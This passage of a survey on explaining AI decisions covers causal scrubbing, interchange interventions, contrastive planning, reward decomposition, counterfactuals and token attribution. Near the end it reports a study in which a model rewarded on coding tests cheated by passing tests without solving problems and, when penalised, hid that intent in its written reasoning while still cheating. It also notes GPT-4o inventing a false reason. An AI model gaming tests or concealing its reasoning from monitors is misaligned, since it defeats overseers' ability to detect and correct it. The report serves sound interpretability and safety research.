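| 5%, dry | Slope and waiting | 0 | 1 |
| 60%, wet | Slope and flat road | 0 | 0 |

On the second input, the reading component had nothing to restore, because the sensor read dry in both runs. A researcher who tried only that input might wrongly conclude that the component does nothing. In the last row, the comparison with Wednesday's trip, both components score 0 because restoring either one alone doesn't put the rover on the slope. But if we corrupt either component in the clean run, the rover takes the flat road, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

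A score of 1 doesn't show that the network needs the component either. Suppose two components both carry the sensor reading, and the network takes the slope at 25% if either of them indicates dry ground. Restoring either one brings back the slope, so each scores 1. But corrupting only one in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still indicates dry ground. *A01* describes the score as evidence of necessity, which is wrong in this case. Patching in both directions would show that either component is sufficient and neither is necessary on its own.

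Researchers can also set a component's activations to zero or to their average. Neither is a neutral way to remove information. If a component outputs 10 on dry ground and 0 on wet ground, setting it to zero sends the rest of the network the signal for wet ground. If half the inputs are dry, the average is 5, a value that never occurs in normal use. For reasons like these, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) recommends *resampling*, which means replacing the component's activations with those from another, randomly chosen input.

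### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching shows that a component matters for some contrast, but not what it represents. *Causal abstraction* tests a more detailed claim, that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a causal model and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each of the model's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a complicated one.

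The test is an *interchange intervention*, which uses two inputs called the base and the source. Suppose the algorithm first puts the battery level into one of three bands (below 10%, 10% to 39%, and 40% or more) and then combines the band with the sensor reading. Let the base be 60% and dry, and the source 25% and wet. The rover takes the flat road in both cases. If we run the algorithm on the base but give it the source's battery band, it combines the middle band with a dry reading and chooses the slope. We then run the network on the base and copy in the source's activations for the part that supposedly represents the band. If the network also chooses the slope, which it does for neither input alone, this is good evidence that the part does represent the band.

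Repeating this for many pairs gives the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's / pairs tested.

If 92 of 100 pairs match, the accuracy is 92%. This figure has to be compared with a baseline, because many interchanges should not change the action. If we draw both inputs at random from the rover's 202 combinations, the algorithm gives the same action with or without the new band in about 64% of pairs. A part of the network that had no effect would therefore score about 64%, provided the network itself drives correctly, and an accuracy of 70% would be only about six percentage points better than that.

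Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes how researchers have applied the method to networks that reason about sentences with negations and quantifiers, and to some vision tasks. It also notes that the researchers have to decide which correspondences to test, and may miss a real structure if they choose the wrong ones. One response is to train the network so that a chosen part plays the chosen role. This can produce a network that is easier to explain, but it doesn't explain the original one.

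### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* also starts with a simple causal model and a correspondence with parts of the network, but it simultaneously makes every replacement that the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still perform its task.

Redwood Research illustrates the method with inputs made up of three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A detects whether the first number is more than 3, component B does the same for the second number, and the third number doesn't matter. Given the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), we may replace A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second, because 5 and 8 are both more than 3. We may not do this for B, because 6 is more than 3 and 0 is not. Anything irrelevant, such as the effect of the third number on A, can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and chooses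 at random from the permitted replacements at every step.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, state the criterion as

E_scrubbed(h, D) ≈ E[f(d)],

where h is the hypothesis, D is the dataset and f is the behaviour to be explained, measured on each example d. In other words, the average behaviour should be about the same after scrubbing. The behaviour is usually the network's *loss*, a measure of error that is lower for better predictions. Redwood Research reports the result as a share of performance:

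share kept = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original).

L_original is the normal network's loss, and L_shuffled is its loss with the correct answers shuffled at random. If L_original is 0.2, L_shuffled is 2.2 and the loss after scrubbing is 0.6, the share kept is (2.2 − 0.6)/(2.2 − 0.2), or 80%.

Redwood Research ran one of its two main tests on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is not, although it has two brackets of each kind. The basic hypothesis is that three *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the string, pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string begins with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of each kind. The third checks that no bracket closes before a matching one has opened.

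The researchers then added details about where these heads get their information. The share of performance kept was 88% with details about the first two heads, 84% with details about only the third, and 72% with both sets. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it can be wrong in more ways. The most detailed version combined activations from as many as 51 inputs in a single run.

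The figure of "72% of performance" doesn't mean that the explanation accounts for 72% of what the network does. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a lower loss, 0.57. This doesn't make the hypothesis worthless, since the scrubbed network is still very confident, and confident mistakes raise the loss a lot.

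The other test examined *induction*, in which a language model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and the text now ends in "Harry", the model predicts "Potter". Many researchers attributed this to a simple mechanism that looks for an earlier copy of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Testing this hypothesis in a two-layer language model preserved only 35% of performance. Redwood Research then allowed the mechanism to compare three consecutive words or word pieces instead of one, let information flow through more paths, and treated three heads in the first layer as a special case. Testing the revised hypothesis preserved 86%.

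The low score is strong evidence that the simple account was incomplete. The improvement to 86% is harder to interpret, because a hypothesis that preserves more information also rules out less. A hypothesis that treated every detail of the network as important would allow no real replacements, so it would score 100%. This is similar to a vacuous pass in model checking. A score therefore means little unless we also know how specific the hypothesis was.

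Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later judged that the project's main contribution was its negative results, which helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and suggests that few people adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. A commenter pointed out in reply that the method has had some success on toy models, including networks that do modular arithmetic.

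### Testing published circuits

Much research of this kind aims to find a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is responsible for most of its performance on some task. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) argues that most studies in the field use their own evaluation methods, which makes their results hard to compare. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies the same statistical tests to six published circuits. The tests check whether the circuit preserves the network's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is necessary.

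Circuits that researchers had built into a network did well on these tests. Those discovered in trained networks met the criteria to varying degrees. One, which completes a program's documentation, passed the test of whether every part is necessary. But *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the connections from two circuits made little difference to how well they reproduced the network's behaviour, so an explanation based on either would have included many connections that didn't matter.

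*MIB* (2025) compares methods that find circuits, and methods that find the parts of a network that represent a given variable, on a common benchmark. The best methods for finding circuits were those that estimate the effect of every connection or learn which connections to keep. The best method for locating variables was *distributed alignment search*, which uses interchange interventions to learn which combination of units represents the variable. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way to split activations into features that people can understand, did no better at this than individual units. A method can score well on the benchmark and still give a wrong explanation.

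### False explanations that pass

Interventions can separate two explanations only if the explanations predict different results. Suppose that in the data, the ground is wet exactly when the weather is cold. A component that detects cold would pass every test for a component that detects wet ground, because causal scrubbing would permit the same replacements under either hypothesis. Redwood Research acknowledges this problem. In the rover's case, it is easy to solve by collecting some readings on cold, dry days, but a researcher has to suspect the confusion first to know which data to look for.

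Averages can also hide errors. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which scrubbing improves the network's results on some inputs and worsens them on others. If two inputs each have a loss of 1 and scrubbing changes the losses to 0 and 2, the average is still 1, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Looking at the loss for each input separately would reveal the problem, and some researchers now do this.

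A hypothesis can also pass because it leaves out something harmful. A network may use a rule of thumb along with a component that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works well, the suppressing component only makes the results worse, so a hypothesis that ignores it can seem to explain all the network's performance despite missing part of the mechanism.

Redwood Research replies that an explanation of a network is always open to later counter-arguments. It proposes an adversarial test in which an opponent can make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes its score most. If the explanation leaves out something important, the opponent can add it and show how the score changes. The test is sensible, but it works only if the opponent can find what is missing.

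*Practical Pitfalls* also warns that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two hypotheses that give the same outputs for every input. A reply posted below it argues that this is true only if the hypotheses treat the computation as a single step. For example, quicksort and merge sort both put a list in order, but they use different intermediate steps. If a hypothesis spells out the steps of quicksort, scrubbing should reject it for a network that uses merge sort. On this view, scrubbing calculates what a hypothesis predicts, and a vague hypothesis predicts less.

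### Several explanations that pass together

More than one detailed explanation may pass the test. In the network where two components both carry the sensor reading, a circuit containing either component alone can reproduce the rover's behaviour. Each circuit is minimal, because removing its only copy of the reading would break it. Two researchers could find different circuits and disagree about where the network stores the reading.

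Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for explanations of small networks that compute simple logical functions and found that this kind of disagreement is common. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm could match the same network under interchange interventions, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

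Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Causal abstraction needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They show that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. The map itself can decode the input from the activations, follow the algorithm and write back activations that produce the right output. In one experiment, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

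One response is to allow only simple maps, as distributed alignment search does by using linear ones. The linear restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues argue that nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Running the same test on an untrained network is a useful precaution. If the method finds the algorithm there too, high accuracy on the trained network is not evidence that the network learned the algorithm.

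Another reply, from Méloux and colleagues, is that we may not need a unique explanation. If an engineer only wants to predict or control what a network does, any explanation that supports the right predictions may be good enough. With either circuit in the rover's network, a wet reading would have led to the flat road, and anyone can confirm this by changing the input. The circuits differ only in mechanism. The mechanism matters to an engineer who wants to remove the reading from the network, because disabling one copy would leave the other working.

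### States that never arise

Patching can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose one part of the rover's network records the exact charge and another records the battery band. If we copy the band from a run at 25% into a run at 60%, the two records contradict each other. The network may then behave in a way it never does in normal use, and we would learn little about its normal mechanism. Resampling is better than setting activations to zero, because each activation is one that the network produces on some input. But a combination of activations from 51 inputs may still be very unusual.

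Defenders of these methods can reply that causal claims often require us to imagine unnatural situations. Halpern's account of Suzy and Billy holds "Billy's rock misses" fixed even when nothing is in its way. Some unnatural states are also useful because they separate things that normally occur together. If the battery band and the exact charge always agree, researchers can tell which one the network uses only by making them disagree artificially.

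The force of the objection depends on what the explanation is for. Causality checking avoids the problem within its own model because it compares only runs that the model allows. An engineer who wants to know whether the dry reading affected the rover's route can also avoid it by changing the reading and leaving the inside of the network alone. For a claim about internal mechanisms, it helps to check whether different replacements give the same result, and whether changing the real input has the effect we would expect from the patched run.

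## Explaining an action against its alternatives

The best way to generate an explanation of why a system took one action rather than another depends mostly on how the system chooses its actions.

| Kind of system | Foil | Where the method finds the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Planner or optimiser | A plan that follows the user's suggestion | The cost of the new plan, or the rules that block it |
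| Agent with explicit goals | Another action it could have taken | The point where the two actions branch in its tree of goals |
| Learned policy | Another action | The rewards it predicts for each action |
| Classifier | Another label | A small change to the input that produces that label |
| Language model | Another word | The effect of each input word on the gap between two scores |

### Planning again

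A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. To explain why its plan includes one action rather than another, we can run it again, forcing it to use the other action, and compare the two plans.

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) try this on a standard test problem in which two rovers have to photograph an object, analyse rock and soil, and send back the results. In the planner's solution, rover 0 deals with the rock and rover 1 does everything else, which takes 53 units of time. To explain why rover 1 didn't take the rock sample, we can remove rover 0's sampling action from the model. The planner then gives rover 1 all the work, and the plan takes 63 units.

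The ten extra units are a good reason to prefer the original plan, but they don't explain why rover 0 now does nothing. Fox and colleagues therefore ask for a plan that uses rover 0 somewhere. The planner sends it to the rock, where it does nothing useful, and the plan still takes 63 units. When they require rover 0 to achieve a goal without sampling the rock, the planner finds no plan at all. According to the problem description, rover 0 can't reach the soil and doesn't carry the right camera, so sampling the rock is the only job it can do. Replanning showed how much longer the alternative took, but people had to work out why.

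Forcing an action may also have no real effect. If we make our rover set out on the flat road, the best plan may be to turn back after a metre and take the slope. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner to return to the state where the person intervened, but it may still rejoin its original plan a few steps later. The comparison also needs an agreed measure, because a slower plan may use less energy. In that case, the answer may be that the planner was minimising time.

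In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turn each question into a constraint on the planning model. Any plan for the restricted model is also valid for the original one, so the same planner can find it. The user can then add another constraint and ask again. In their warehouse example, a robot called Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan, and a user asks why it doesn't do this at least eight minutes later. The new plan finishes 7.5 minutes later than the original, and the user can see that this is because Tom is still in the way when the other robot needs the shelf.

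To find out which questions to support, Krarup and colleagues showed plans to 15 people and collected 168 questions. They classified 151 (89.9%) as contrastive questions that their method could handle. But 92 of the 151 only contrast using an action with not using it. Ruben, who thinks "rather than not" adds nothing to a question, would call these plain why-questions. The other 59, or 35% of all 168, are about a different action, order or time.

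They also tested the method on 840 randomly generated questions. For each problem, the median extra planning time was less than 4 seconds. The planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 questions, including 30 of the 120 that removed an action. As with verifiers, a timeout doesn't show that the alternative is impossible.

On the harder problems, forcing the alternative action often led to a better plan than the original. One random replacement shortened a plan from 256 units of time to 171. This can happen because a planner usually returns the best plan it can find in the time available, and a better one may exist. The correct answer to "why not the other action?" is then that the other action would have led to a better plan, which the planner did not find.

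### Finding the rules that block an alternative

An optimiser searches for the best solution that satisfies a set of constraints. To explain its recommendations, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, use a solver to check whether any solution follows the user's suggestion and is at least as good as the recommended one. This avoids having to work out the best alternative. If no such solution exists, the solver looks for a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold together, and a language model describes them in words.

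One of their examples is a degree that lasts six semesters, starting in autumn. The optimiser puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and a student asks why it isn't in semester 4. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn, so students must take it by semester 5. Before that, they must take one of two other subjects, both of which require Programming Fundamentals. They must take that other subject by semester 4, and so Programming Fundamentals by semester 3.

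The solver can give three kinds of result. The suggestion may break the rules, as here. It may be allowed but lead to a worse solution, in which case the minimal set includes the requirement to match the recommended solution. Or there may be no conflict, which means the suggestion is just as good.

Lera-Leri and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, why Programming Fundamentals wasn't in semester 3, without giving it the solver's result. Semester 3 would have been just as good, but the question implied that there was a reason against it, and GPT-4o made one up, answering that this would violate the prerequisites of other subjects.

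Even when a language model is given the solver's result, its explanation can leave out some of the constraints. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the blocking constraints either as a plain list or as a graph linking constraints that share a variable. For the degree plans, its explanations mentioned 84% of the constraints on average with the graph and 64% with the list. For a set of project schedules, the figures were 85% and 69%. They chose GPT-4o in March 2025, so current models may well leave out fewer.

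An omission can matter more than these averages suggest, because the argument needs every constraint in a minimal set. A student who isn't told that Operating Systems Programming runs only in autumn has no reason to think that semester 4 is too late. However, the set that Lera-Leri and colleagues print for this example isn't quite minimal. It includes two rules about when the intermediate subjects run, which the argument doesn't need, so an explanation that left them out would lose marks unfairly.

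The method is usually fast enough for a conversation. For the project schedules, it took a median of 3.3 seconds to find the blocking constraints, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem.

### Filtering an agent's reasons

Some agents have goals that their programmers wrote down explicitly. A *belief–desire–intention* (BDI) agent, for example, has a tree of goals with different ways to achieve them, and chooses among those ways according to its beliefs and preferences.

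*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to get coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card. Ann's office has better coffee, but only when Ann is there. The shop has good coffee but is expensive. Today Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

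Winikoff's full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" has six factors:

- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- A staff card was available.
- Its own card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Now suppose the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's. The algorithm finds the lowest goal in the tree that lies above both actions, which here is getting a staff card, and filters the factors as follows:

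1. Drop any goal that lies above both actions. The agent wanted kitchen coffee whichever card it used.
2. Drop the conditions attached to those goals, such as the availability of a staff card.
3. Drop the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising.
4. Keep preferences and unavailable options only if they belong to the point where the actions branch or to a later choice. This removes Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee.

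Two factors remain. The agent's own card was available, and it prefers its own card to a colleague's.

Lipton's difference condition would keep only the preference. It would exclude the availability of the agent's own card because the colleague's card was available too, just as it would exclude the invitation from Monash if Oxford also invited Lewis. Winikoff's filter removes what lies above both actions in the tree, but it doesn't compare the conditions for one action with those for the other.

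It can also keep factors that concern neither action. If we apply the same definition to "Why did you fetch your own card instead of going to the shop?", all six factors remain, including Ann's absence, which explains why the agent didn't go to her office but has nothing to do with the shop.

The filter can still make explanations much shorter. Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. The median contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full one had more than about ten factors. If nobody specifies a foil, the algorithm keeps every factor that would matter for at least one possible foil, so it shortens the explanation less.

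### Comparing predicted rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions lead to more reward. Many such systems learn a *Q-value*, Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards usually counting for less. They choose the action with the highest Q-value. The rule for choosing actions is the system's *policy*.

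A single Q-value doesn't show what makes an action attractive. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore split the reward into meaningful types and learn a separate prediction Q_c for each type c. The difference between two actions for each type is

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

Suppose a rover has learned to drive with rewards for saving time, saving energy and not tipping over. Compared with the flat road, the slope scores 3 points higher for saving time, 2 higher for saving energy and 1 lower for not tipping over. Its total is 4 points higher, so the rover takes the slope.

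With many types of reward, a full list would be hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages total 1, so the time advantage of 3 is enough by itself. Energy alone would also be enough, but ties are broken in favour of the larger total, so time is selected. The method then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all the selected advantages necessary, which here is the tipping risk. The resulting explanation is that the time saved by taking the slope outweighs the risk of tipping.

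That is true, but it fails a causal check. If the two routes took equally long, the slope would still win by 2 − 1 = 1, so the time saved did not make the difference by itself. If the tipping-risk difference were −4, the explanation would have to include both time and energy, and removing either would make the rover choose the flat road. A minimal sufficient explanation shows which advantages are enough, but not always which ones the choice depended on.

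The reward-based explanation also covers only what the rover stands to gain by taking the slope, which is time. Someone who wants to know which inputs led to this choice would need information about the battery and the sensor.

The predictions have to be about what the system will actually do. An earlier method, HRA, trains each Q_c as if the system will later pursue only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with gold and treasure, where collecting the treasure ends the game. In the cell just below the treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until time ran out. Its treasure prediction was based on collecting the treasure later, and its gold prediction was based on going back for the gold, but the agent did neither.

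Their own method first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total over all types, then updates every Q_c towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺),

where r_c is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ discounts future rewards. All the predictions then describe the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that they converge to the correct values when the system stores a separate value for each state and action. With neural networks there is no such guarantee.

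In a simulated moon landing, the decomposition showed that a trained lander's decisions depended almost entirely on extra rewards the designers had added to guide learning, such as a penalty for high speed. The rewards for landing safely and not crashing hardly mattered, even close to the ground. In the agent trained with HRA, the predicted values for some penalties were large and positive, which should be impossible. The researchers traced this to the software that adjusts the network during training. Both findings would be useful to a developer, and neither would be visible from a single Q-value.

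### Searching for a different input

A classifier takes an input and outputs a label or a score. We can ask what change to the input would have produced a different output, even if we know nothing about how the classifier works inside. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Given an input x, a classifier f and a target output y′, they look for the x′ that minimises

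λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large when the output is far from the target, and the second is large when the new input is far from the original. They increase λ and repeat the search until the output is close enough to y′. A method that can train the classifier can usually do this search too, because it only has to adjust the input instead of the weights.

The answer depends on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

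d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k is the median distance of feature k from its own median in the data. A change therefore counts as small if the feature normally varies a lot. This measure also favours changing a few features rather than many.

Suppose the rover's sensor outputs a moisture level from 0 to 100, and the rule treats 50 or more as wet. On our trip the moisture level was 30 and the battery was at 25%. If the MAD is 20 for the battery and 10 for moisture, raising the battery to 40% is a distance of 15/20 = 0.75 and raising the moisture level to 50 is a distance of 20/10 = 2, so the closest counterfactual is a fuller battery. In a valley where the MAD for moisture is 40, the moisture distance falls to 20/40 = 0.5, and the closest counterfactual is wetter ground, even though the rule and the trip are the same.

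A search can also get stuck on an answer that isn't the closest, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other results as additional explanations, which helps if the closest counterfactual would require someone to change something they can't.

A decision may depend on a feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged. The search returns only some of the changes that would have altered the decision, so if it changes only an applicant's income, race may still have mattered. If it changes the applicant's race, the decision depended on race.

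Images are harder to explain this way because the same kind of search produces *adversarial examples*, which are images that a classifier mislabels because of changes too small for people to notice. Such a change is a correct counterfactual, but it explains almost nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues say that x′ should be a realistic input as well as a close one, and that counterfactuals for images won't be reliable explanations until researchers can describe what a realistic image is.

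A counterfactual explanation is also different from a contrastive one. Winikoff points out that a contrastive question asks why the system did what it did, whereas a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something it didn't do. "If the battery had been at 40%, the rover would have taken the flat road" gives an operator one way to get the rover onto the flat road. It leaves out the dry reading, which also made a difference between the two routes. A contrastive explanation would cite both, as the logical methods do when they list every minimal set of features that could change the decision. (Miller's "counterfactual questions" are contrastive in this sense, since they ask why something happened rather than a foil that did not.)

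### Comparing two possible words

A language model scores every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. There are often tens of thousands of these, so the question "Why this word?" has many possible foils.

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", and it continues with "barking". The usual *attribution* methods, which measure how much each input word contributed to an output, tend to attribute this output mostly to "from", because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That explains why the model didn't choose "bark", but not why it chose "barking" instead of "crying".

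Yin and Neubig therefore explain the difference between two scores. One of their methods erases an input word and measures how much further the score of the actual output falls than the score of the foil:

contrastive score = (fall in the output's score) − (fall in the foil's score).

With made-up numbers for "barking" and "crying", the calculation might look like this:

| Word erased | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Contrastive score |
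|---|---|---|---|
| from | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| dog | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| stop | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", while "from" supports both words equally and so cancels out. If the foil is "walking", the important word is "stop", since people are more likely to want a dog to stop barking than to stop walking. Activation patching often measures the same kind of difference between scores, but it changes the network's internal activations instead of the input.

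Erasing words one at a time requires running the model again for each one. Yin and Neubig also adapt two methods that use the *gradient*, which estimates how much a tiny change to each input word would affect the difference between the scores. These methods need less computation but only approximate the effect of removing a word.

They evaluated the methods on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" calls for "themselves" rather than "herself". On GPT-2 and a similar model, the contrastive methods generally gave words like "teenagers" higher importance scores than the ordinary versions did, and the ordinary versions sometimes did no better than random scores. The advantage was usually greater when the important word was further from the word being predicted.

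This test assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the models relied on the grammatically relevant words. A model might choose "themselves" because of "many", and an attribution method that correctly reported this would score lower. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes *plausibility*, whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people, from *faithfulness*, whether it reflects how the model reached its output. Agreement with grammar is closer to plausibility. Erasing a word does test the model itself, but the resulting input may be unlike anything the model normally receives.

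Current systems also produce much more than a single next word. Sun notes that researchers have recently adapted attribution methods to outputs of many tokens, including in two papers from 2026. Agents that carry out long tasks are even harder to explain. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that methods designed for single predictions poorly suit systems whose decisions build on one another. Suppose an agent deletes a file because of a note it wrote to itself an hour earlier. Attribution might correctly identify the note, but the agent's reason for writing it would still need explaining.

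### Asking the model itself

We can ask a language model why it gave one answer rather than another, but the reply is more text from the same model and isn't guaranteed to describe how it reached the original answer. GPT-4o's false reason about semester 3 concerned an optimiser's decision, and a model can just as easily give false reasons for its own decisions.

We can check an explanation if it makes a prediction. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues (2025) asked language models to change an input so that their answer would change, then ran the models on the changed inputs. The changes usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually made one too small to affect the answer.

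For a model that drives the rover exactly as the three lines do, this would be like replying "I would have taken the flat road if the battery had been at 95%", which is true but gives little idea of where the threshold is. If asked for the smallest change, the model might answer 27%, which is false because the threshold is 40%. An engineer could find the threshold by trying different battery levels, without asking the model anything.

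Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can look like a record of how they made the decision, and it can be informative, but training can make it less so. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model from OpenAI on programming tasks where it could cheat by passing the tests without solving the problem. When they penalised it for written reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the cheating had mostly stopped. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

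Removing a shortcut is a better test of whether a model relied on it. Suppose a language model drives the rover, and someone has left the recommended route in a file the model can read. The model writes that it chose the slope because the ground was dry. To check this, an engineer can delete the file and change the sensor reading separately, and see which one alters the route.

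## Which alternative people mean, and whether contrast helps them

A contrastive explanation compares an action with the alternative a person has in mind, but people often ask "why?" without stating that alternative. An operator who asks why the rover took the slope may have expected it to take the flat road or to wait. An explanation that addresses the wrong alternative would be of little use to the operator.

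### How people infer the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested three ideas about how people work out the foil. People might choose the alternative that seemed most likely beforehand, the one most similar to what happened, or the one that, judged after the event, could have happened instead. The researchers wrote 15 short stories (five scenarios in three versions each) with three candidate foils per story, and divided 200 participants into four groups. One group read a why-question about each story and chose the foil the asker meant. The other three groups did not see the why-question. One chose what could happen next, another chose which alternative was closest to what happened, and the third chose what could have happened instead.

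For each of the 45 candidate foils, Besch and Gerstenberg compared the percentage of people who chose it in the first group with the percentage in each of the other groups. The correlation was 0.82 for what could have happened instead, 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for prior expectation. Judgements of what could have happened accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, and adding the other two raised this only to 72%.

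Learning what happened can change which alternative seems natural. In one story, a room is hot, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than an open window. At this point a reader might expect Frank to act. But then Sally opens the window, which suggests that she is hot too or wants to do Frank a favour. Now the most likely alternative is that Sally turns on the air conditioning instead.

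Asking what could have happened instead comes close to asking for the foil, so the high correlation may not reveal much about how people arrive at it. Participants also chose from a list, and because they read the questions, they couldn't hear which word the asker stressed. Besch and Gerstenberg told participants to assume the asker knew as much about the story as they did. But people who ask about an AI system often can't see all its inputs, which makes their foil harder to guess.

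Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the stories to four language models, 50 times each. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's matched it in 10. Two smaller models matched it in 6 and 5, and random guessing would give about 5. Even the best two resembled the participants much less closely than two halves of the participants resembled each other. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first. Developers have released stronger models since, but nobody seems to have published the same test on them. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that, for now, people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why.

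### Learning from a contrast

If an explainer can predict the foil, the contrast may teach people something. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities.

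The AI recommends Pilates for Natalie. An ordinary explanation lists everything in its favour: the intensity suits her, it builds muscle and flexibility, and people usually do it indoors and in groups. The contrastive explanation compares Pilates with resistance training, which many people would choose for her. Resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates is preferred for flexibility. A separate model, trained on the choices of people who had no help, predicts this alternative, called the foil. The foil is that model's top choice other than the AI's recommendation.

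Participants first chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with one of five kinds of support, and finally for five more without help. The table shows the results for the last five characters, adjusted for how well participants did on the first five. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Support during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Effect size compared with no AI |
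|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 0.40 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 0.47 |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% | 0.65 |

Compared with ordinary explanations, contrasts with a predicted choice had an effect size of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), or about 0.4 more correct answers out of five. On the 14 supported tasks, the two groups did about equally well (56% and 58% correct) and followed the AI's wrong suggestions equally often.

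The contrastive form alone probably doesn't account for the gain, since a contrast with a random exercise did little better than an ordinary explanation. The difference between predicted and random foils was not quite significant (d = 0.26, p = 0.09), so the evidence that a good foil matters is only suggestive. A good foil could plausibly help because, whenever the AI was right, the predicted foil was the wrong answer people were most likely to give, so the explanation corrected a common mistake.

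People in this study learned how to choose exercises. Someone could learn that Pilates is good for flexibility without getting any better at predicting what the AI will recommend. Buçinca and colleagues tested people straight after the tasks, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts. The improvement was also uneven. With predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

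### Trust and preference

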